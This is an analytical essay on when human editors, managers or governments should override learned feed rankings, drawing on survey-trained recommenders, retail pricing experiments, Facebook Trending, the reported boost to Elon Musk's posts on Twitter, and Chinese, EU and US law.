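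Twitter's 2023 code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a like, and X's August 2026 release gives it ten times the weight. If replies are the cause, X could narrow the gap by lowering a single weight. But the evidence that they are is thin. It rests on 961 reactions, few of them replies, from 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

### Rankings trained on survey answers

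Video platforms have gone further and trained their rankings on surveys. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* describes how Kuaishou asked viewers "Are you satisfied with this video?" after they had watched for at least seven seconds or reached the halfway point. In a seven-day test on about 5 per cent of traffic, the new ranking raised the platform's measure of satisfied answers by 0.9 per cent in one part of the service and 0.5 per cent in another. Dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7 and 1.1 per cent respectively. Watch time rose by about half a per cent in both, so the platform did not have to trade engagement for satisfaction.

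Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) claims a similar combination of higher engagement, retention and satisfaction for Facebook's short videos. According to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026), Meta's survey asks "How well does this video match your interests?" This differs from asking whether a video was worth watching. Someone trying to give up gambling, for example, may find that betting videos match their interests but aren't worth watching.

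A third test shows how loosely engineers can use the word "satisfaction". *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) describes a correction for bias in satisfaction labels, which its team added to two existing rankings, including Kuaishou's survey-trained one. Every reported measure improved, but those listed under user satisfaction are retention, viewing time, likes, follows, comments and shares. All except retention are ordinary engagement signals, and none is a survey answer, so the test can't show that people were more satisfied.

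All these results come from companies testing their own products, and the measured gains are small. The results still weaken one argument for overriding, because they suggest that a model can learn some of what clicks don't measure.

### Quality articles in a Japanese news app

A test at Gunosy, a Japanese news app, comes closer to an editorial override. For *The Effect of News Article Quality on Ad Consumption* (Iizuka, Seki and Kato, 2021), three members of the company's content quality team assessed articles. An article counted as high quality only if all three agreed that it was credible, objective and free of vulgarity, with a headline that matched the text. In 30 days of logs, the low-quality articles got more clicks, but readers were less likely to scroll to the end of them.

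For a month-long test, the company randomly divided a group of users in two. One half saw the usual ranking. The other half had high-quality articles inserted in the top three slots, directly above an advertisement. These articles changed at least every five hours during the day.

| Change with high-quality articles | iPhone users | Android users |
|---|---|---|
| Click-through rate on articles | −3.2% | −4.1% |
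| Advertising sales per user | +3.6% | +5.6% |

Clicks on advertisements also rose. Holzleitner and colleagues say in their summary of the test that good articles raised the click-through rate, but this is true only for advertisements. The articles lost clicks overall, as the example feed does when an editor pins P to slot 1.

Iizuka and colleagues suggest that people may trust a service more when it shows them good journalism, and so be more willing to buy through it. They also suggest that low-quality articles may hold people's attention, while less tempting ones leave more of it for the advertisement below. If so, a boring article would work nearly as well as a good one. This second explanation fits the extra clicks on advertisements better than it fits another result, that Android users who clicked were also 4 per cent more likely to go on to buy or sign up for something.

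The test had no reader survey, so it provides little evidence of whether people found the articles worthwhile. But it shows that an override can reduce the engagement signal and still make money.

### The argument and its starting point

The general case for overriding a learned ranking has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The ranking score leaves out something that matters.
2. The person who overrides it knows about the thing left out.
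3. The override acts on that knowledge.
4. So the override improves the feed by a standard that includes what the score left out.

Someone who trusts behaviour more than words will reject the argument from the start. Economists have traditionally preferred to judge what people want by what they do, because survey answers may not predict behaviour and respondents may say what they think the researcher hopes to hear. On this view, readers who call an article a waste of time but keep clicking on similar ones are showing what they really want.

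Behavioural signals can conflict, though. Gunosy's readers clicked more on the low-quality articles but abandoned them sooner, so anyone who relies on behaviour alone has to decide which behaviour counts. Some psychologists explain such conflicts by distinguishing fast, automatic choices from slower, reflective ones. Clicks mostly record the fast kind. Someone who scrolls all evening and later regrets it may be expressing a real preference both times.

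The more practical objection is that an operator who finds something missing from the score should add it instead of overriding the result. The survey-trained rankings do this, and a newsroom can build its own values into the formula. Users can also give more detail than a one-word answer. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people described what they wanted in an interview. Less than half (48 per cent) preferred the resulting feed, but only 29 per cent preferred the baseline. When people specified their feed manually in a structured format, the results were almost even, with 33 per cent preferring the new feed and 28 per cent the baseline.

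A better signal is the right remedy for P. There is little reason to employ an editor to keep promoting stories that a survey-trained model could find. But survey data are too scarce to score each story separately. Kuaishou shows its questionnaire with about 0.5 per cent of video views, and fewer than 2 per cent of those questionnaires get a click, so a video needs at least 10,000 views for each answer. If A and P each had 100 answers, from at least a million reads apiece, the gap of 0.004 between their scores would still be only about one standard error. The model therefore has to use evidence from similar items, and a news story may be out of date before any readers have answered a questionnaire about it.

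News services also face the problem of people who read headlines but rarely click. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes POPROX, a research newsletter that uses surveys partly to learn what these "passive" readers think of its recommendations. The POPROX team is considering whether it needs incentives to get enough responses.

Even a perfect satisfaction signal would not capture Q. The survey-based timeline that Milli and colleagues built shows that sorting by what people want to see can remove views they might need to hear. Re-ranking by values that users report, as in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, comes closer, but an operator cannot learn from a user's concern for fairness that the voting rules have changed. A better signal therefore reduces the number of overrides an operator can justify, leaving mainly those for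 new stories and public importance.

### Whose judgement

An editor who puts Q first overrules the readers as well as the model, because the readers' clicks and survey answers both favour P. This looks like paternalism, which means interfering with people's choices for their own good.

Part of the answer is that the story can also benefit people who don't read it. One person who turns up at the polling station without the right document loses a vote. If thousands do, the result may change for everybody, including people who never use the feed. A click or survey answer records only what the story did for the person who gave it. Placing Q first for this reason is more like issuing a public health notice than telling people what to enjoy.

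The form of the override matters too. If Q is placed above P, readers can still scroll past it to P, one slot down. An exclusion takes away an option, so it needs a better reason. Readers also need to be able to tell that someone has intervened. People who open a newspaper's home page expect editors to have arranged it and can go elsewhere if they dislike the result. TikTok did not label heated videos, so its users could not tell which ones staff had boosted or decide whether to leave because of it.

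A little evidence suggests that users would make similar choices themselves. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 put together a news feed for an imaginary person. Their feeds drew on more reliable sources, as rated by the company NewsGuard, than a feed built to maximise engagement, and the participants considered them more satisfying. The participants also included posts to entertain the person. But the researchers had recruited only people whose own behaviour differed from what they said they wanted, and people may make more high-minded choices for someone else than for themselves.

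Bias is harder to answer, because it affects whether editors know what they claim to know. Journalists who all live in the capital may sincerely believe that a strike on its railway matters more than one elsewhere. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, found a similar problem among managers at the clothing chain Zara, whose departures from a system's price recommendations tracked whatever was most salient to them. For an editor, that might be a story that rival newspapers are leading with.

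Removing the editors would not make the feed neutral. Epstein and colleagues found that X's ranking conflicted more with the stated values of Democrats (a correlation of −0.23) than with those of Republicans (−0.04). In a replication, the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive. These results show that a learned ranking can have a slant, but not that an editor's would be smaller. A publisher could look for an editor's slant by recording a reason for each override and having a second editor judge the story without knowing the first editor's decision.

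### Overrides of prices and stock

Retailers have tested more directly whether people who override an algorithm have information it lacks, and whether they use it well. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha report on a car parts retailer that let its merchants override a data-driven tool. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent overall. They raised it for products whose sales were still growing, but lowered it for mature and declining products.

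This pattern supports the idea that merchants had private knowledge, but only about products with little history for the tool to learn from. Merchants also intervened on products with long histories, where they had less to add. In feeds, the obvious parallel to a product with little history is a breaking story, because editors have information about it that a model trained on yesterday's clicks lacks.

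A later experiment had the opposite overall result. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) found in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* that letting merchants at a spare parts chain adjust the forecasts used by an inventory algorithm raised profitability by 4.92 per cent on average. The merchants changed an input and the algorithm still made the final decision, much as a journalist's news value is an input to Aftenposten's formula. The two experiments may have differed in many other ways, so comparing them does not establish that people should adjust inputs and leave outputs alone.

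The most detailed evidence comes from the online fashion retailer Zalando, where an algorithm sets prices for each country and managers can override them with larger discounts. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that randomly blocked these discounts without telling the managers who proposed them. The first trial ran for 15 days on about 33,000 products and targeted the half of the managers' interventions that the company's software predicted would do worst. Blocking them cut revenue by 60 per cent and raised profit by 237 per cent. The profit increase is probably so large partly because profit started from a low base, since some of these products were losing money at the managers' prices.

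The second experiment covered about 650,000 products for 13 days and blocked every intervention. This had no clear effect on total profit. Among the products that managers had discounted, blocking the more promising half of the interventions reduced profit. Blocking the less promising half seemed to increase it, but the increase was not statistically significant. Evidently, the managers knew some things that the algorithm did not, but also made many mistakes.

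The mistakes probably arose partly because managers proposed the same discount for a product in every country. A manager who noticed a change of fashion in one country would therefore cut the price in all of them. Like these uniform discounts, a pin is too broad to reflect what the person using it knows. An editor may know that Q matters mostly to people who have recently moved house, but a pin shows it to everyone.

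Zalando could predict which interventions would do badly by comparing the expected profit margin at the manager's price with the margin at the algorithm's. The check works there because the managers want to make money and the algorithm is designed to do so. Editors often override a ranking because they reject its goal, so a newsroom could not safely run the same check with predicted clicks. It would block Q, which loses the most clicks, and allow a pin on A, which changes nothing.

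The retail experiments apply only partly to feeds. They suggest that specialists add most when an item is new, and that a uniform override wastes some of their knowledge. They can't show whether editors recognise public importance, because none of them measured anything like it.

People can also catch gross errors, which takes much less insight than outperforming an algorithm in ordinary cases. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca describe a textbook that automatic pricing offered for $23 million, and thousands of products that went on sale for a penny. The news recommender's link between a synagogue attack and Holocaust Memorial Day was a similar error, which people could notice without any special skill in forecasting what readers want.

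### When the feed improves

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion does not quite follow. The override also pushes other items down, and the loss from this may exceed the override's benefit. The missing premise is that the benefit exceeds the loss.

Suppose a feed contains only P, A and Q, in that order, with examination probabilities of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4. This feed yields 0.0396 worthwhile reads per visit. Moving Q to the top lowers the yield to 0.0314, a loss of 0.0082, but gives Q an extra 0.6 looks per visit. If a look at an important story is worth 0.03 worthwhile reads, those looks add 0.018, more than twice the loss, so the override is worth making.

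Editors will sometimes be wrong about importance, and then the override causes a loss with no benefit. With these numbers, an editor who makes many such overrides has to be right about 46 per cent of the time to do more good than harm. If a look is worth only half as much, that rises to 91 per cent.

Moving Q to slot 2 instead loses only 0.0022 worthwhile reads and gives Q an extra 0.2 looks. At the original value of 0.03 per look, the editor has to be right only 37 per cent of the time, but the gain from being right is also smaller. Slot 2 is the better choice if the editor thinks Q is less likely than not to be important, and slot 1 is better if the editor thinks it is more likely.

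## Political, commercial and legally required overrides

An editor can put voting rules at the top of a feed to inform readers. The same tools work just as well for helping a candidate, winning a business partner or obeying a government. Users can rarely tell these motives apart by looking at a feed, so they depend on what the operator tells them or what someone leaks.

### Facebook Trending

In January 2014 Facebook launched Trending, a short list of popular news topics shown beside the main News Feed. On 9 May 2016 the technology site Gizmodo published claims by anonymous former workers that the people running the list had suppressed conservative topics and inserted others. Facebook (2016) gave its fullest account of the system two weeks later, in a letter to the Senate Commerce Committee.

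Software looked for sudden increases in posts about a subject and, from mid-2014, also scanned headlines from news sites. It queued possible topics for reviewers hired through the consulting firm Accenture, who accepted or rejected them and wrote short descriptions. Another algorithm personalised the list for each user. The reviewers had three tools for changing the result, all of which Facebook renamed during the dispute.

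| Old name | New name | Use, according to Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklisting | Revisit | Removes a topic from the queue for up to 24 hours |
| Injection | Topic correction | Replaces a badly chosen topic or merges related ones |
| Boosting | Topic prominence | Makes a widely reported topic more likely to appear in users' lists |

Reviewers removed about half of all topics from the queue at some point. Two-thirds of those removals were of topics unrelated to a real event, such as #lunch, which becomes popular every day around noon. *Information About Trending Topics* (Osofsky, 2016), an earlier explanation from the company, put the rejected share at about 40 per cent, and either figure mostly reflects how crude the software was.

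Most of the injections that Facebook described only renamed topics that were already trending. When someone found a Malaysia Airlines towelette in Australia, the software proposed the topic "Western Australia", and reviewers changed it to the missing flight, MH370. But reviewers also added a topic that the software had failed to supply, "Ferguson", about the police shooting of Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri. The algorithm looked for sudden increases in discussion, and a subject that stayed at a very high level for days no longer produced one.

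Reviewers checked ten news outlets, including Fox News, The Guardian and The New York Times, to decide whether to boost a topic. A topic that led the coverage at five of them got a slight boost, and one that led at all ten got a stronger one. Facebook reserved a third level for unusually important events, and had used it in that form only for the terrorist attacks in Paris and Brussels. Even a third-level boost didn't guarantee that a topic would appear in every user's list.

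### The leaked guidelines and the charge of bias

In Facebook's first response to Gizmodo, Tom Stocky, who ran Trending, wrote that "we do not insert stories artificially into trending topics". On 12 May The Guardian published the reviewers' 21-page guide, which suggested otherwise, as Quartz's *Leaked documents show Facebook’s trending stories are often hand-picked by humans* pointed out. The guide allowed the editorial team to "inject a newsworthy topic", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Release of Facebook 'trending news' guidelines raises new questions*. Facebook also confirmed that outside news feeds could supply topics, so some items in Trending were not trending on Facebook, as Gizmodo's *Facebook Admits Its Trending Section Includes Topics* reported.

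The guide proves that the tools existed and that Stocky's description was misleading at best, but not that anyone used the tools for political ends. To investigate that charge, Facebook examined more than 600 decisions about the people and events named in the press, and interviewed all the current reviewers and some former ones. Reviewers had accepted topics about the Republican senator Ted Cruz more than 160 times and about his colleague Rand Paul 50 times. These figures rule out a blanket ban, but they don't show whether reviewers rejected topics selectively. The comedian Steven Crowder never appeared on the list, but internal messages show that one reviewer called a topic about him "news we need" while doubting that his video was recent.

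Facebook also analysed more than 3,000 decisions from the previous 90 days, classifying each topic by the declared politics of the people who posted about it. It reported "virtually identical" rates of acceptance, blacklisting and boosting for liberal and conservative topics. Equal rates can hide bias if one side's topics more often concern real news. If 50 of 100 liberal topics and 60 of 100 conservative topics concerned real news, reviewers who accepted 50 of each would have rejected at least ten legitimate conservative topics. The 90 days also covered only the early months of 2016, and Facebook could not reconstruct reliable logs from before December 2014.

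Until July 2015, Facebook's reviewers could accept a topic only if its first 12 posts included one from a news organisation, a primary source or a verified page. Facebook conceded that this rule may have blocked or delayed stories that major news organisations had not covered. If more of those stories came from the right than from the left, the rule would have held back more conservative topics even if every reviewer applied it fairly.

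Anonymous former workers accused Facebook of political suppression, but the allegation remains unproven. Facebook did the only detailed check of it, and said it could not rule out isolated improper actions or unintentional bias.

infoDOCKET's *U.S. Senator Thune Asks Facebook's Zuckerberg for Answers on Political Manipulation Allegations* (2016) reports that John Thune, the Republican chairman of the Senate committee, asked for a list of every story removed or injected since January 2014. Facebook's missing logs would have made a complete list impossible. After receiving the company's reply, Thune said that private companies were fully entitled to espouse their own views. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Thune Statement on Facebook Response to Questions About “Trending Topics” Bias Allegations*, he was concerned that Facebook's talk of an objective algorithm might mislead users.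 The digital rights group EFF objected to the inquiry, arguing that any resulting legislation would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

### Trending without its editors

Facebook promised the Senate that it would stop boosting topics and using lists of news outlets. It dismissed the editorial team on 26 August 2016. Facebook's *Search FYI* announced a more automated system in which people would no longer write descriptions but would still check that each topic concerned a real event.

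Facebook's editors had verified topics independently and could reject a linked article as biased or as clickbait. The engineers who replaced them had a much looser rule. According to The Washington Post's *Facebook has repeatedly trended fake news since firing its human editors*, their instructions were to accept any topic with three recent articles from any source, or with one recent article and five related posts.

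Within days, Trending featured a false report that Fox News had fired its presenter Megyn Kelly for secretly supporting Hillary Clinton. Facebook apologised and said its reviewers had mistaken the story for a legitimate one, according to the Star-Advertiser's *Facebook changes to Trending Topics questioned after blunder*. It also said the story had met the conditions for acceptance because enough articles repeated it.

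The Washington Post then recorded every story that trended on four accounts during working hours between 31 August and 22 September. It found five fake stories and three that were profoundly inaccurate, including a tabloid claim that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a controlled demolition. The newspaper probably missed others, since Facebook personalised the lists. Its record starts after the editors had left, so it cannot show how many more hoaxes appeared without them. The Kelly story is better evidence of the effect of removing the editors, because it passed the new test and would probably have failed the old one.

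Trending still depended on human decisions after August 2016, because people had chosen the rule that counted articles instead of judging whether a story was true. In January 2017 Facebook stopped personalising the list within each region and added a publisher's headline to each topic (Facebook, *Continuing Our Updates to Trending*, 2017). It closed Trending the following year, when the feature existed in only five countries and produced less than 1.5 per cent of clicks to news publishers (Hardiman, *Removing Trending From Facebook*, 2018). The Senate had paid less attention to the ranking of News Feed, which was a much larger part of Facebook than Trending.

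### The boost to Elon Musk's posts

On 12 February 2023, President Joe Biden and Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter a few months earlier, posted their support for the same Super Bowl team. Biden's post received nearly 29 million impressions and Musk's about 9.1 million. Two days later, Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system* reported that Musk had flown back to San Francisco on the night of the game to demand an explanation, and that about 80 people had worked on the problem.

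By Monday afternoon, according to the report, engineers had exempted Musk's posts from Twitter's quality filters and from the rules that stop one account from flooding the feed. They had also multiplied his posts' scores by 1,000, using what staff called a "power user multiplier" that applied only to him. Many users saw a dozen or more of his posts when they opened the app that day.

In the example feed, a factor of 1,000 would raise an item with a click probability of one in 10,000 to the same score as A. Almost any sign of interest would put the item first, so the boost would work much like a pin. Platformer also described the boost as "a constant score", and if engineers gave every Musk post the same high number, personalisation played no part in scoring them.

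Raising an item's score can't increase its audience any further once the item is first in the feed. In the example feed, moving an item from slot 5 to slot 1 multiplies the number of people who look at it by only five, even if its score rises a thousandfold. This may be why Platformer could report both a thousandfold factor and view counts that were only at the high end of Musk's recent average. Some of the engineers also thought that his posts had been appearing only half as often as they should. If they were right, a smaller correction could have been a legitimate fix.

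Platformer based its report on internal documents and interviews with people familiar with the events. It added that the boost was still in place on Tuesday, at a lower factor. Musk had joked that day about adjusting the "algorithm". He seemed to be acknowledging the flood of posts, but the joke doesn't confirm its cause.

Musk denied the report on Friday. *Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a 'disgruntled employee'* (Mollman, 2023) quotes him as saying that six months of likes and views, especially in proportion to his followers, proved it false. He blamed a bug that had briefly given replies the same prominence as original posts. He also said the source was a former employee with a grudge and that Twitter would take legal action. The reporters, Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton, called his account of the source "completely false" and stood by their story.

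Musk's explanation could account for the number of replies in people's feeds, but not for the exemption from filters that Platformer described, and a general bug should have promoted everyone's replies. A review covering six months could also miss a boost that ran at full strength for a day or two. On balance, Platformer's report is more convincing than the denial, though its figure for the exact size of the boost comes from unnamed sources.

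### Measurements from outside

The February 2023 Twitter audit, in which users rated their own timelines, happened to cover the disputed days. For each author, Milli and colleagues subtracted the number of posts in the chronological timelines from the number in the ranked ones. Musk had the largest difference by a wide margin. To them, this seemed to support the allegation that his posts received unusual amplification.

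The count does not show the cause, because Musk had about 129 million followers and a model trained on engagement might have ranked his posts highly anyway. Differences in raw counts also tend to be larger for accounts that many participants could already see. Comparing his amplification immediately before and after the reported change would be a better test of the boost.

Graham and Andrejevic later found that engagement with Musk's posts rose sharply from around 13 July 2024, when he endorsed Donald Trump for president shortly after an attempt to assassinate Trump. Views increased by 138 per cent and reposts by 238 per cent, The Independent reported, and the rise was larger than for other accounts in the comparison. Tech Policy Press' *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* calls the findings preliminary. The rise is also hard to attribute to a change in ranking, because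 an assassination attempt and an endorsement by the platform's owner would have drawn people to Musk's account anyway.

*Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) used 120 artificial accounts to collect over 9 million posts from X in October and November 2024. Accounts that followed nobody received a right-leaning selection by default. Using artificial accounts let the researchers control what each "user" did, but *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) notes that results from such accounts may not hold for real people.

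A model could learn a political slant from the behaviour of active users, so a slant does not prove an override either. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), which studies the visibility of accounts before Twitter became X, presents its results as a description of what users saw, not as proof of what the algorithm caused. Researchers would need a log of overrides to show that a person had intervened, and X's 2026 code release does not include one for February 2023.

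### When the law requires an override

China requires companies to intervene in their rankings. Four government agencies jointly issued its rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect on 1 March 2022. Article 11 requires companies to set up mechanisms for "人工干预" (manual intervention) and user choice, and to present information "符合主流价值导向" (in line with mainstream values) in important places, such as the first screen of the home page, lists of popular searches and pop-up windows.

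In Chinese official usage, "mainstream values" are broadly those the Communist Party endorses. The article does not specify how many slots such content should fill or whether companies should pin it, boost it or choose it by hand. A company can comply by reserving a fixed slot at the top for this content and letting its model rank the rest of the feed.

Article 14 of the same rules forbids companies from using algorithms to manipulate rankings or control popular-search lists so as to influence public opinion. Together, the two articles let the state direct what appears at the top but bar companies from doing so for their own purposes. Companies must also tell users that an algorithm is making recommendations and publish its basic principles, but this disclosure does not identify the items that officials wanted people to see. In November 2024 the authorities began a campaign against problems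 with platforms' algorithms, including the manipulation of popular-search lists.

European proposals are narrower and concern access to public-service media. In Britain, the Media Act 2024 requires major connected-TV platforms to give the public broadcasters' apps appropriate prominence in television menus, but this requirement doesn't affect how YouTube ranks videos. In July 2025 the regulator, Ofcom, made a non-binding recommendation that public-service programmes, especially news and children's programmes, should also be prominent on video-sharing platforms such as YouTube, and said there was a strong case for legislation.

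The EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive lets member states require appropriate prominence for media services of general interest. The European Commission must evaluate the directive by 19 December 2026 and can propose changes alongside its evaluation.

Extending prominence rules from menus to personalised feeds would require a clearer definition of prominence, because an app can have a permanent place on a television's menu, but a feed gives every user a different list. If the law required one slot in five for public broadcasters, a platform could comply by giving them slot 5 of the example feed, which gets only 8 per cent of the looks. A required boost would mostly reach people who already watch public broadcasters. A required share of impressions would be harder to evade, if the regulator also specified when the software may count an impression.

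There is a good case for helping people find reliable local news that a global platform has little reason to promote. But a government that decides which outlets qualify also gains influence over what people watch. The danger is smaller when an independent regulator applies published criteria than when officials can demand prominence for particular stories.

### Disclosure under the Digital Services Act

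The EU's Digital Services Act requires more explanation for a demotion than for a boost. Under Article 17, platforms must give affected users a statement of reasons only when they restrict content, including by demoting it, because they consider it illegal or in breach of their terms.

Article 27 covers ranking more generally. Platforms must set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance, along with any options for users to change those parameters. The largest platforms must also offer at least one ranking that doesn't rely on profiling the user.

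| Override | Who has to be told |
|---|---|
| Demoting one post for breaking the terms | The affected user, with reasons |
| Lowering a whole category of posts by a standing rule | All users, through the terms, if the rule is a main parameter |
| Boosting one post for a day | No one individually |
| Pinning an article on a newspaper's home page | No one, because the act covers platforms that distribute users' content |

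A one-day staff boost to a single video would be hard to describe as a main parameter. A lasting factor of 1,000 for one account could more plausibly be called one, because it would determine the first item in many people's feeds. The act does not specify which boosts count as main parameters.

Commercial boosts can also fall outside the rules on advertising. The act requires platforms to label advertisements, but defines these as content that a platform presents in return for payment. When TikTok heated a creator's video in the hope of a later deal, the creator had not necessarily paid for it, so the video did not clearly need a label. Users may still care about the company's motive as much as they would about a payment.

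Regulators can learn more about recommenders than users can. The largest platforms must assess the risks their recommenders create and explain the design and logic of those systems to the authorities on request. In January 2025 the Commission ordered X to hand over internal documents about its recommender and any recent changes, and to keep documents about future changes. A year later it extended its investigation to X's move towards a ranking based on Grok. Regulators could discover an undisclosed boost this way, but the users who saw the boosted posts would not receive a notice.

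The European Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since August 2025, gives news organisations some protection. Before a very large platform restricts the visibility of a recognised outlet's content for breaking the platform's terms, it generally has to explain why and give the outlet 24 hours to reply. Like the older law, this duty covers restrictions, so boosting a rival outlet would not trigger it.

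### *Moody v. NetChoice*

American law protects many overrides as speech. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws that limited how large platforms could remove or demote users' posts, and the trade association NetChoice challenged them. The Supreme Court ruled on both cases in *Moody v. NetChoice* on 1 July 2024 and returned them to the lower courts, which had not examined the full range of services the laws covered.

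Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion nevertheless explained that the First Amendment protects a feed such as Facebook's News Feed when the platform selects and arranges other people's posts by its own standards, because this is expression, much like a newspaper editor's choice of articles. A state may not interfere merely because it wants a different balance of opinions. On this reasoning, Facebook would have had strong protection against a legal complaint about the selection of topics in Trending, even if its reviewers had favoured liberal ones. A false statement about how the reviewers chose topics would raise a different question.

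The opinion did not cover feeds "whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online", which give people what they seem to want without applying the platform's own standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately that such feeds might be protected differently, because an algorithm that merely follows users' behaviour may not express anyone's views.

Human overrides could therefore strengthen an operator's constitutional position. A standing rule against misleading health advice is evidence of a standard, unlike a ranking based purely on predicted clicks. Musk may be weakening a legal argument that X would want to use when he calls its feed "purely AI", although the company's many rules would still help it in court.

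In September 2025 a federal appeals court largely refused to block a California law restricting personalised feeds for children, partly because whether a feed is expressive depends on how the particular algorithm works. In August 2024 another appeals court, relying on *Moody*, held in *Anderson v. TikTok* that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech and so fell outside the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. Under that reasoning, an operator that claims a ranking as its own expression may gain protection from regulation but lose some protection from lawsuits. A different appeals court read the liability shield more broadly in a 2025 case about Facebook's algorithm.

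In January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the law against TikTok's Chinese ownership, relying on the government's concerns about data collection. It did not decide whether secret manipulation of a feed could justify a ban.

The Florida and Texas laws in *Moody* also required platforms to explain individual decisions to the users affected, and the Court told the lower courts to consider whether this would unduly burden the platforms' expression. A duty to explain every demotion might fail that test at the volumes large platforms handle. A duty to publish totals, or to record the few boosts that staff apply by hand, would be much less burdensome.

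### Disclosure and manipulation

The case for disclosing each override is that people cannot otherwise judge the feed or the person changing it. The overrides in Trending and the boost to Musk's posts both became public through leaks. In each case the company disputed what its workers said, and outsiders had no reliable record to check. Workers also took a risk by talking, as Musk's threat of legal action shows.

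Disclosure could also deter abuse. An employee may reconsider boosting a friend's video if the disclosure will include a name and a reason.

Operators reply that spammers and political campaigns would exploit the information. Under Trending's replacement rule, for example, three recent articles from any source were enough, so anyone who knew the threshold could have put a hoax on three websites and tried to create a spike in posts about it.

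This objection is much weaker for a single past decision. Learning that staff boosted a concert video doesn't tell an outsider how to get a boost the next day. Secrecy about thresholds also lets bad rules last longer, because nobody outside can criticise them. Facebook abandoned its list of ten news outlets within weeks of its publication.

Privacy is a better reason for confidentiality when the override is a demotion. A public register of restricted posts could expose someone to ridicule for a post that few people had seen, and might bring it the attention that the demotion was meant to prevent. The author still needs to know about the demotion, but a private notice is enough for that, and the public can be given totals instead of a list of posts.

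A delayed public register seems a reasonable compromise for boosts. An operator could list each manual boost after a week, with its size, duration and reason, and show the exact thresholds of its standing rules only to auditors. Boosts during an election campaign would still need a live label, since the vote could take place before they were listed. The auditors would also need access to the ranking system's logs, because an owner who can order engineers to boost a post can also order them to leave it off the register.
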